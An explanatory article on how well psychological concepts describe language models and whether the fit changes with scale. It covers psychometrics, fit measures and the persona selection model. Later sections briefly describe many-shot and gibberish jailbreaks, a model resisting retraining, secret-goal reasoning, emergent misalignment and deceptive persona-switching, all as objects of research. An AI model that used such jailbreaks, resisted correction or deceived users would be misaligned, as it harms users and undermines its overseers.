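# How well concepts from psychology and social science describe language models, and whether the fit changes with scale

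## What it means for a human concept to describe a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Such models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and well-known ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini converse with people in ordinary language. Researchers have therefore borrowed words from psychology and social science to describe them. They give models personality questionnaires, test them for biases that psychologists have found in people, offer them choices to see what they prefer, and look for social norms when several models interact.

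A human frame is a concept or theory developed for people or societies, such as a trait, bias, preference or norm, and then applied to a model. Its fit is how well it describes or predicts what the model does. Many human frames concern a construct, which is psychologists' term for a property, such as extraversion or anxiety, that they can't observe directly and must infer from answers and actions. Decades of testing support this inference for people, but that support does not automatically carry over to language models. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, points out that a new kind of respondent changes what a test score could mean, even when the answers look sensible.

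### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Developers build a conversational model in two stages. In pre-training, they give it the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread, and train it to predict the rest. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

Predicting text well takes more than knowing grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28. To continue it correctly, a model needs some version of the multiplication procedure. They also describe a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants, so a model that writes such stories well must track those things in some form. A model's personas are the characters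 it can write or speak as. They may be real people, invented people, or not people at all. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to take on 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to ghost and hive.

A base model has no fixed speaker. After a question, it may produce an answer, more questions, or the rest of a web page where the question might have appeared. Prompting alone partly fixes this. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's request. This made another helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model itself.

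Post-training changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Developers take dialogues between a user and the Assistant and adjust the parameters so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful ones less so. Lu and colleagues list the usual methods: training on selected conversations, rewards from a second model that has learned which replies human raters prefer, and training against a written specification of the desired character. Many developers now also reward correct answers reached through step-by-step reasoning. Post-training produces the Assistant, the persona that speaks by default. How deep the change goes is a matter of theory. According to the persona selection model, the theory that gives the Anthropic essay its title, post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the base model could already write.

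The Assistant is distinct from the program that produces its text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the essay, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs readers can discuss without supposing that he exists. In a small experiment that illustrates the distinction, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully post-trained model, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. Instead of writing a poem, the model treated the sentence as a fragment of a programming notebook and filled in the notebook's technical data. The researchers found that post-trained models usually behave like base models without this formatting, but they also reported exceptions in which the Assistant's preferences affected other text.

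### A simulated farmer, the model's own view, and a group

Suppose a researcher asks a model twice whether the government should pay farmers to leave part of their land unplanted. In one prompt, the researcher tells the model to answer as a 60-year-old farmer would, and the model strongly agrees. In the other, the researcher asks for the model's own view, and the model mildly disagrees. The same parameters produced both answers, but the model has not contradicted itself, because the researcher asked for different things.

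The farmer's answer is a simulation, which the researcher uses to predict what particular people would answer or do. The prediction can be checked against real farmers. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of test on the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. It defines groups by country or region, sex, age, education, class, religiosity, and rural or urban home, keeps only questions that at least thirty members of a group answered, and compares the model's predicted distribution of answers with the real one. The distribution matters because farmers disagree among themselves. If six in ten say yes, a model that always answers yes gives the most common reply but misrepresents the other four in ten.

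The model's own view is part of its default behaviour, meaning what it does when nobody asks it to imitate anyone. These answers aren't predictions of what a farmer or anyone else would say, so they can't be right or wrong about that person. A researcher can still ask which human group the default answers resemble, but a close match would only describe the model's leanings and would not make the model a good predictor of that group. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) separately measured how well a model's default opinions matched those of various groups and how well they matched once the prompt named the group, which the paper calls steerability. A model could in principle score high on steerability for several groups that disagree with one another, but its default answers cannot closely match all of them. In most cases, naming the group improved the match by a similar factor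 for all groups, so the groups that a model had represented poorly by default were still represented less well than the others.

Skill at imitation is therefore weak evidence about the Assistant's character. For example, a model's ability to imitate cautious and reckless people equally well does not show that the Assistant is cautious or that it is reckless.

In practice, a prompt that gives a model an identity differs by only a sentence from one that doesn't. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compares instructions such as "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats" with prompts that mention no identity. Lu and colleagues put the same 240 questions to each model in its many roles and again with instructions such as "Respond as yourself". A model told to act as a lawyer may reply that it is a language model and can offer legal advice, and the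 researchers needed a separate category, "somewhat role-playing", for such answers. A model told to act as a farmer may likewise keep the Assistant's manners. If its answers don't match those of real farmers, it may lack knowledge of farmers, or it may have the knowledge but never fully leave its default persona.

A human concept can also describe a group of interacting models, or copies of one model, that exchange messages, bargain or vote. Norm, conformity and cooperation are examples of such concepts. The group's behaviour depends partly on the rules of interaction, such as who sees which messages and in what order. Ziems and colleagues studied only single models because those rules add further design choices. A researcher also can't predict the group's behaviour from its members alone. Lin describes work in which model agents reproduced human behaviour in a bargaining game and in simulated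 versions of Milgram's obedience experiments, but failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, where many people guess a quantity and their separate errors cancel out in the average. The model agents shared one body of knowledge, so their errors were not independent. For the same reason, a researcher who treats a thousand answers from one simulated farmer as a survey of a thousand farmers will report far too much certainty.

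### Resemblance, prediction and cause

Suppose a model writes "I am anxious" after a user threatens to delete its work. A researcher who calls the model anxious could mean three things. The first is resemblance, meaning that the model produced words an anxious person might produce. The second is prediction, meaning that an observer can use the label to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried yet, such as avoiding risky options or asking for reassurance. The third and most demanding is cause, meaning that some state inside the model affects its behaviour as anxiety affects a person's, and that the behaviour would change if that state changed.

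(Lin's review has a ladder of its own, from describing a model, through simulating people with it, to using it to explain human thought. Its top rung asks for more than a cause inside the model, since the model's processes must also be informative about human ones.)

A model's resemblance to people can fail to predict how it will behave, as in a result that Lin recounts. Researchers gave LLaMA2-70B, a model from Meta, a series of tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and feel. It did badly on most of them but beat both humans and GPT-4 at recognising a faux pas, where the reader has to notice that a speaker did not know something. When the researchers rewrote the stories to imply that the speaker did know, the model still attributed ignorance. Its high score had come from a fixed tendency to attribute ignorance, which happened to match the answer key, so "social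 insight" no longer described its answers once the stories changed. Well-known test items and typical answers to them also appear on the web, so a model, unlike most human test-takers, can repeat the pattern without having any general disposition behind it.

Human concepts sometimes help predict a language model's behavior. Marks and colleagues reason that if Claude has a preference against answering harmful requests, one should also expect it to object to retraining that would make it comply. Those two attitudes go together in people, so an observer can make this prediction without knowing anything about how the model works internally.

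A concept can predict behaviour well without identifying its cause. Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. The claim that he could add predicted his taps well on new sums, as long as someone who knew the answer stood in view. But he was responding to small, involuntary movements by the people around him. Lin uses the case to warn that a model's answers may follow regularities in text where a person's answers follow a feeling or a judgement.

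To support a causal claim, researchers have to intervene. Lin uses a causal theory of measurement, under which a test measures an attribute only if the thing being tested has that attribute and changes in the attribute change the score. Anxiety is hard to measure in a model by this standard, because in humans it presupposes a sense of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established these in current models. Other human concepts may presuppose less. Researchers can also intervene on a model in ways that they cannot with a person, by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening internal features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human writing made the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates the default Assistant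 from the average of the other roles. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities completely. This is also causal evidence, but the cause it identifies is something like "Assistant-likeness", which is not a standard concept in psychology. Researchers can therefore find a cause of a model's behavior without showing that a human psychological term refers to anything in the model.

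A causal match does not guarantee resemblance either. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 while solving much harder mathematical problems. Marks and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is trying to portray a human-like character but lacks the ability to do it well, much as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will make a fictional chemist wrong about it too. That may be right, but the explanation needs independent evidence that the model is attempting such a character, because otherwise it could be applied to any odd behaviour.

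None of these claims by itself shows that a model has experiences. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes treating a chatbot's talk as role-play, so that people can keep using familiar words such as "knows" and "thinks" without ascribing to the model human characteristics it lacks. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains that, on this view, it is acceptable to say "LaMDA is in pain" about Google's dialogue system as shorthand for "in pain within the fiction". *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) also treats a chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation as role-play and finds no self there worth preserving, although it allows that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might narrow the gap between role-playing the desire and having it.

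A psychological concept can predict a language model's behavior without showing that the model feels anything. Hamlet's grief helps a reader anticipate the next scene, though nobody in the text is grieving. Evidence that an internal representation causes the behavior does not show feeling either. Marks and colleagues report that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for characters in stories. A representation of distress might therefore shape both the Assistant's words and a fictional character's, and few people would conclude that the character suffers. This argument does not prove that models lack experience. Marks and colleagues consider it plausible, but highly uncertain, that AI systems are conscious or have moral status.

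### What "scale" can mean

Claims that models become more or less human-like "with scale" may refer to any of five quantities. The most literal is size, the number of parameters, which ranges from 0.2 billion to 70 billion in the models that Ziems and colleagues tested. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> in the same researchers' controlled experiments. Size and compute are related but separate, because the same amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text.

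The amount of post-training is a third quantity. Most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training until new methods for training reasoning appeared around September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That ratio can now reverse. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more compute to post-train its coding model than had gone into pre-training the base model. This is the developer's own figure for a specialised product, so it doesn't show that such a ratio is typical.

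Researchers also compare model generations, such as Alibaba's Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. A new generation may bring different data, methods and sizes all at once. Finally, researchers compare models by capability, measured by scores on standard tests of skills such as knowledge, reasoning and programming. Ziems and colleagues combine scores from more than a dozen such tests into a single number for each model.

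These quantities can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many tasks because OpenAI had put more into post-training. If a researcher found GPT-5 less human-like than GPT-4.5, the result would fit equally well with human-likeness falling with capability, falling with post-training, or rising with compute.

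Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how well models predict people's responses in psychological experiments. Qwen base models improved from one generation to the next. Over the same generations, the disadvantage of the instruction-tuned versions relative to their own base models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 in standardised units. This does not show whether the tuned models became worse in absolute terms, since the gap would also widen if both versions improved and the base models improved faster. Capability is also an unreliable guide to how well a model simulates people. Ziems and colleagues found that the correlation between the two ranged from 0 to 0.85, depending on the task and population. Where it is near zero, a higher benchmark score gives no reason to expect a more accurate simulation.

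## How fit is measured, and what a rise or fall would look like

Researchers can score a model's predictions about people against those people's real answers. To describe the model's default behaviour with a human concept, they have to argue that a score measures that concept, and then show that the concept helps them predict what the model will do next.

### Matching people's answers

The negative log-likelihood of a person's recorded answer is the logarithm of the probability a model gave that answer, with the sign reversed. With natural logarithms, which all the examples here use, an answer scores 0 if the model gave it a probability of 100%, 0.69 if 50%, and 3.0 if 5%. Researchers average these scores over many answers, and a lower average means a closer match. Binz and colleagues score models this way on transcripts of psychological experiments, each with the instructions, the stimuli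 and every response one participant made. Their best model averaged 1.557. If that figure also uses natural logarithms, a model would get the same score by giving every actual response a probability of about 21%.

For a whole group's answers, a common measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each possible answer, the researcher takes the share of people who gave it, *p*, and the probability the model predicted, *q*, and adds up:

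KL = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

The total is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose 70% of a group say yes and 30% say no. Model A predicts 60/40 and model B predicts 95/5.

- Model A: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.02
- Model B: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) ≈ 0.32

Both models pick the majority answer, so a test that looked only at the most probable answer would rate them equal. By KL divergence, B is about fifteen times as far from the people as A, because it left so little probability for the 30% who said no. Someone who knew nothing about the group and guessed 50/50 would score about 0.08, which is also much better than B. For comparison, the lowest average that Ziems and colleagues found among 35 existing models was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar on the World Values Survey. (The comparison is only rough, since survey questions can have more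 than two options.)

For a group's answers, the average negative log-likelihood equals the KL divergence plus an amount that depends only on how much the people disagree. Even a perfect model of the group can't score below that amount, which is 0.61 for a 70/30 split and 0.33 for a 90/10 split. A score of 0.65 is therefore close to the best possible for a 70/30 split but poor for a 90/10 split, so researchers can't compare averages from different sets of questions without accounting for how much people disagree on each set.

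The economics paper *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) separates the error that even the best possible prediction rule would make from the error due to regularities a theory fails to capture. A theory's completeness is its improvement over a naive guess, divided by the largest improvement possible with the same information. With 50/50 as the naive guess, model A's completeness is about 74%, and model B's is negative because it predicts worse than the guess.

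KL divergence becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer someone chose. Total variation distance avoids this problem. It is the share of probability that would have to move between answers to make the distributions identical, which is 10% for model A and 25% for model B.

Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *RADIUS*, combine the total variation distance between simulated and real answers with a check on whether the simulation ranks the answers correctly, since either measure can mislead when used alone. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer survey questions as 1,000 different people. On a question about public spending on the problems of big cities, the simulation ranked the three answers exactly as real respondents did, but 984 of the 1,000 simulated people chose the most popular answer, compared with 58% of real respondents. On another question the distance was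 only 8%, but real respondents preferred the first of two statements by 53% to 46%, while simulated ones preferred the second by 54% to 45%. Which error matters more depends on whether a researcher wants to know how divided the public is or which side would win a vote.

A model may also match people badly for more than one reason. Post-trained models tend to put most of their probability on one answer, as model B does. Binz and colleagues checked whether this alone explained why post-trained models predicted people less well than base models. If it did, the post-trained models' most probable answer should have matched people's answers at least as often as the base models' did, but it matched less often.

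The mix of questions could also affect whether base or instruction-tuned models appear to fit better. *SimBench* (2025), which uses total variation distance, found that base models were generally more accurate on questions that divided people, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agreed.

### What a score means

A questionnaire produces a number, and a number labelled "extraversion" is evidence about extraversion only if there is good reason to read it that way. Construct validity is the accumulated case for such a reading. Lin lists five kinds of evidence that contribute to it:

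- The items cover the whole construct. A study of moral reasoning that uses only trolley problems fails here.
- The process that produces the answers is the kind of process that the score presupposes.
- The answers hang together as theory predicts, so that items about extraversion agree with each other more than with items about neuroticism.
- The score is related to other things as it should be. A model that scores high on conscientiousness should, for instance, complete tasks more accurately.
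- The uses people make of the score are defensible. Researchers go wrong here if they take a stereotype from the training data and report it as the model's own attitude.

Lin combines this with a second tradition, causal inference, which concerns whether a study's design supports its conclusion. Experiments on models need both. Suppose a researcher tells a model that everyone agrees with some claim, asks for its opinion, and finds that its answer shifts. To call this conformity, the researcher has to show that the shift came from the mention of agreement and not from, say, a longer prompt, and that it reflects something like social pressure. In people, conformity involves status and a need to belong, whereas the prompt may only have made words of agreement more probable.

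The ladder of claims mentioned earlier comes from Lin's dual-validity framework, which requires more evidence for stronger claims. A researcher who uses a model as a tool, for instance to sort texts by topic, needs to show that it is accurate and that its results hold when the prompt changes slightly. Saying that the model itself is agreeable or anxious also requires evidence of construct validity. To claim that the model simulates people, a researcher must show that its answers reproduce human distributions or experimental effects, and that they still do so when the format, task or population changes. Using a model to explain human thought is at the top of the ladder and requires the most evidence.

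One step in this order is debatable. A researcher who only wants to forecast survey answers can test the forecasts on new respondents. If the forecasts are consistently accurate, that would justify using them for similar questions, whether or not the model has any trait.

A score also has to be repeatable. Random error weakens every correlation, so a test's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. Lin gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, which couldn't correlate above about 0.63 even with a perfectly measured outcome. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the measurements were noisy.

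Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, took this limit into account. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five groups with very high internal consistency (0.93 or more, where 1 is the maximum). Then 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies for the same five qualities. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations with the questionnaire of 0.55 to 0.78, but the average correlation was 0.09. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, and even that is uncertain with only 25 models. Because the items were based on how language models behave, a mismatch between human traits and models can't be the whole explanation. The simpler reading is that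 models' self-reports have little to do with their behaviour.

### Comparing a human concept with a rival

Even a concept that predicts behaviour may be unnecessary. Suppose a researcher calls a model risk-averse and correctly predicts that it will take the safe option in a series of new gambles. If the safe option always came first, the rule "it picks the first option" would have predicted the choices just as well. A better test is whether the human concept predicts unseen behaviour more accurately than a rival explanation that does not use it. To see whether fit changes with scale, researchers can check whether this advantage grows or shrinks as models become more capable.

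Here is an invented example, in which a human concept and a rival each predict what two models will do in 200 new cases.

| | Human concept right | Rival right | Advantage of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 140 (70%) | 120 (60%) | 10 percentage points |
| Large model | 150 (75%) | 148 (74%) | 1 percentage point |

The concept predicts more accurately in the large model, but it now adds almost nothing to the rival's predictions. Someone who looked only at the first column would see the rise in accuracy and report a better fit.

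With only 200 cases, though, we couldn't be confident that the concept's advantage had declined. Suppose that in each model there were 60 cases where one prediction was right and the other wrong. In the small model, these would split 40 to 20 in favour of the concept, which would rarely happen by chance. But the 9-point fall in the advantage, from 10 points to 1, would have a margin of error of about 11 points. A real study would need several times as many cases.

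In the large model the same 60 cases would split 31 to 29. The concept would still be right 31 times where the rival was wrong, so it might hold information that the rival lacks. A better test compares the rival alone with the rival and the concept together.

The concept also has to rule some results out. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs completeness with a second measure, restrictiveness. As *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes it, researchers generate artificial data and see how closely the theory can be made to fit them. If a theory can fit almost any data, its fit to the real data is weak evidence for it. Explanations that appeal to personas can be this flexible, as with the model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9. A researcher can reduce this risk by writing down, before seeing new cases, what the persona would do in them.

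An obvious rival explanation for a questionnaire score is a habit of answering towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this habit from the trait by using items worded in opposite directions. On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier might give 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". Half the difference between the two answers is 1, so this person scores one point above the midpoint for neuroticism. The average of the two answers is 3, the midpoint, so there is no bias. A model that gives 4 to both items has a neuroticism score at the midpoint and a bias of one point.

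Meyer and colleagues attributed 81–90% of the differences between 56 models to this bias, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. The models also clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, which is evidence against a strong trait that they all share and that a comparison between them would miss. The analysis breaks down existing answers and doesn't predict new behaviour, so it is not a full test of the kind described above. Still, any claim about a model's traits should have to explain its answers better than this bias does.

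Model size is another possible explanation for benchmark scores. Researchers sometimes look for a few underlying abilities that would explain a model's scores on many benchmarks, but Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the abilities found this way are often proxies for the number of parameters. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size from ability, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws. A label such as "reasoning" should pass a similar test before anyone treats it as an ability distinct from size.

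*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full test. The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales. Most of the scales describe the abilities or knowledge that a question demands, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and draw partly on research into human cognition. From these ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess, they predicted whether each of 15 models would answer correctly. They compared this approach with two other methods. One used a numerical summary of the words in the question, and the other was a language model they had trained to make the same prediction from the question's text.

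The researchers scored each predictor by how often it ranked a question that the language model got right above one that the language model got wrong, where 0.5 is chance. On familiar kinds of question, the scales and the trained model both scored 0.84, and the word summary scored about 0.81. On tasks that none of the predictors had seen, the scales scored 0.81, the trained model 0.79 and the word summary 0.74. The scales' human-derived concepts therefore had the largest advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where a real regularity should predict better than a superficial one.

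The study's figures for Meta's Llama models also bear on scale. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the scales were 0.003 behind the trained rival and 0.026 ahead of the word summary. For the 405-billion-parameter model, they were ahead of both, by 0.006 and 0.039. These results show no sign that the concepts became less useful in larger models, though the changes are small and come only from familiar kinds of question. The study also looks at abilities, using questions that have a correct answer, and traits and preferences could behave differently.

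### What would count as a rise or a fall

A claim that human concepts fit better or worse "with scale" needs to specify the kind of fit. The table lists the evidence that would support each version of the claim.

| Kind of fit | It rises with scale if | It falls with scale if |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts people | KL divergence or negative log-likelihood goes down on the same set of new human answers | either measure goes up, even if the model still picks the majority answer |
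| Default behaviour resembles people's | the model's choices, errors and variability come closer to those of a specified human group | they move further away, whether towards correct answers or towards mistakes that people don't make |
| A human concept predicts default behaviour | the concept's advantage over the best available rival grows on unseen cases | the advantage shrinks, even if the concept's own accuracy goes up |
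| A human concept names a cause | changing the internal state that the concept refers to alters more of the behaviour that the concept covers | the same change has narrower effects, or effects that the concept doesn't predict |

The rows can move in different directions, so a researcher who reported only one of these trends would give a misleading picture.

A model's answers can become more consistent without the concept fitting it better. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that small instruction-tuned models gave more stable and coherent personality profiles than small base models. It tested separately whether those profiles predict behaviour, using tasks with known links to personality in people. Comparing only two models also gives weak evidence of a trend, since one of them may be unusual.

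### Other explanations for a trend

Test items in the training data are a particular problem for comparisons across scale, because larger models may remember more of them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires. When the researchers hid the key word of an item, GPT-4o supplied it 40% of the time. Within the GPT-5 family, the figure rose from 34% for the smallest model to 54% for the next and 79% for GPT-5 itself, although the largest Qwen3 model did worse than the smaller ones. The researchers also told models to aim for a particular score. GPT-4o missed the target by 0.77 points on average and GPT-5 by 0.10, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point scale.

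Memory may not be the only cause of that last result. A model can infer that agreeing with an item about being talkative will raise its extraversion score, even if the questionnaire was not in its training data. Either way, a more capable model can more easily produce a coherent profile without having the traits it describes. New items can rule out memorised wording, but a model may still infer what they are meant to measure.

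Ceiling effects can hide a trend or create one. Ziems and colleagues found that models predicted human choices with over 90% accuracy in a few experiments, which leaves little room for improvement. Suppose a rival predicts 190 of 200 cases correctly and a human concept predicts 198. The concept's advantage is only 4 percentage points, but it removes a net eight of the rival's ten errors. In the invented example above, the concept removed a net 25% of the rival's errors in the small model and 4% in the large one, so a ceiling does not explain that decline. The ceiling is lower where people disagree. If a group splits 70/30 and nothing is known about its members, no predictor can average more than 70% accuracy on their answers.

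A similar problem occurs among the smallest models. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, and five of them, including two of the smallest (about a billion parameters each), gave the same number for every questionnaire item. If slightly larger models answer the items properly, answers will appear to become more human-like with size, but the models may only have become able to do the task.

Wording can affect results as much as what a researcher wants to measure. Lin cites a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. If larger models were less sensitive to such details, their answers would look more like settled preferences for that reason alone. Testing every model with the same set of several wordings reduces the problem but does not guarantee measurement invariance, meaning that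 items relate to a construct in the same way in humans and models.

Size and post-training often change together, but researchers can separate their effects in two ways. One is to compare base models, which have had no post-training, at different sizes. Ziems and colleagues did this with 85 base models that shared one architecture and one collection of training text. Their second set, of 35 base models from seven families, reached larger sizes but also differed in data and training methods, so a trend across it could have several causes. The other way is to add post-training to a fixed base model, as Binz and colleagues did. They couldn't do this for the largest recent Qwen models because no base versions were available. The evidence that best separates the two effects therefore comes from models much less capable than the leading ones.

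The hardest confound to remove arises when the correct answer differs from the usual human one. In a sample transcript from Binz and colleagues' data, a participant has to say which strings of letters are English words and rejects "seaplane". A model that knows the word will tend to mispredict the participant's key press, and a better vocabulary may make the prediction worse. On a question that nearly everyone answers correctly, the same gain in knowledge would make the model look more human-like. Whether a study finds a rise or a fall in fit can therefore depend on how many of its tasks people get wrong. Researchers can report the two kinds of task separately and include "it gives the correct answer" as a rival explanation. If a large model takes the safe gamble only when that gamble also has the higher expected value, this explanation will predict its choices better than risk aversion does.

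## Theories of why human concepts should or should not carry over

A good score can show that a human concept describes a particular model, but not why it does or whether it will describe later models as well. To answer those questions, researchers need a theory of what a language model is. The main theories disagree about whether concepts should come from psychology, the training process, the social sciences, or a new vocabulary.

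### The Assistant as a character

The persona selection model gives the most direct reason to expect psychological concepts to carry over to language models. If the Assistant is a character that the network learned to write in pre-training, its traits come largely from descriptions of people. Psychological concepts would then apply to the character, but not necessarily to the network.

Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a language model predicts text partly by inferring the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. That same year janus, a pseudonymous writer, called the model a simulator and its characters simulacra, and compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a world without having any aims in it. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used the game of twenty questions to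 show how such a simulator differs from a person. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot may never settle on one. If a user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it can name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. In 2025 another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, pointed out that developers had asked base models to play an assistant who hardly existed in any text, so the models had to fill in the character from their training data, including science fiction.

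Marks and colleagues describe post-training as a way of giving the model evidence about who the Assistant is. Each training example raises the probability of the characters who would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others. This follows the form of Bayes' rule:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 90% to a sincere Assistant and 10% to a sarcastic one. Its developers then train it on a reply that a sarcastic character would give 20% of the time and a sincere one 2% of the time. The products are 0.02 and 0.018, so this one example would raise the sarcastic Assistant from 10% to about 53%. (The numbers exaggerate how much a single example does, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to claim that training does nothing except update probabilities in this way.)

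Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and a conversation can shift their probabilities further. Users can sometimes get around safety training by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant that obeys harmful requests. According to the theory, this works because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys such requests.

The theory also helps explain some behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to reward. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard goal of a runaway AI in thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, and think the model learned it from text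 about AI. So the Assistant draws on fictional machines as well as people, and fiction about AI may sometimes be a better guide to its behaviour than human psychology.

### Can odd errors refute the theory?

If the Assistant is a human-like character, its mistakes should look human, but some don't, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In another example, a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirms the sum in its reasoning but begins its answer with "No", then corrects itself and apologises. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to imagine such a string persuading a human-like character.

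Marks and colleagues attribute all of this to poor execution by the network. In the case of 3 + 5, they suggest the model has learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable, but also that it answers "No" to simple questions about sums, perhaps because such questions are often tricks. These traits conflict, which might make the Assistant hard to portray consistently. They compare the gibberish strings to getting a novelist drunk, which changes what the characters do without giving them any reason to do it.

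They say an error would count against their theory only if it served some purpose other than portraying the character, as it would if a novelist got the boiling point of water wrong to send readers a coded message. But a researcher who sees only the wrong number can't tell a coded message from a mistake, so almost any single error is compatible with the theory.

That makes the theory hard to refute with errors alone, though researchers could test the "failed acting" explanation in other ways. If a model can't tell which of two decimals is larger, it should make the same mistake when it writes a mathematician into a story or continues a textbook. If only the Assistant gets it wrong, a lack of ability doesn't explain the error. Errors that do come from a lack of ability should also become rarer as models become more capable.

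The theory's successes raise a similar problem. In emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code makes it malicious elsewhere. The theory explains this by pointing out that malicious people write such code. A sceptic could object that the theory would also have explained the model staying benign, since most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. But the theory only requires malice to become more likely than it was before training. Still, predictions made in advance would be stronger support.

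### How much the character explains

The Assistant's character may not account for everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether it does, a question they call exhaustiveness.

On the operating system view, the network itself is neutral, and every goal belongs to a character it simulates. Post-training may add simple mechanisms, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but no new goals. If this is right, someone who fully understood the Assistant's psychology would have little left to explain about the model. The strictest version of the view, in which the network remains purely a predictor, seems too strong, because in an experiment with coin flips the Assistant's preferences affected text that was not the Assistant's speech.

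The opposite view, called the shoggoth view, is that the network has its own goals, which need not resemble human ones, and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. The name comes from a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which people online began drawing in a smiling mask to represent a chatbot. If this view is right, a psychological profile of the Assistant could fit every conversation so far and still fail once the network stopped playing the part.

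The router view lies between these two. Post-training might leave the characters human-like but add a simple mechanism that chooses among them. For example, if a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a different character. The system would then behave as if it were trying to hold the user's attention, even though none of the characters had that goal.

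Marks and colleagues give another example, about honesty. Suppose a model can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write an Alice who lies, or it could write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened, but the system still misleads the user. The human concept of honesty would describe both characters correctly but would not capture the system's deception.

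Which view is right may depend on how much post-training a model receives. There are two reasons to expect characters to stay central. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training data, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Second, training may adapt an existing character before it builds a new source of goals, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of growing a separate set for each.

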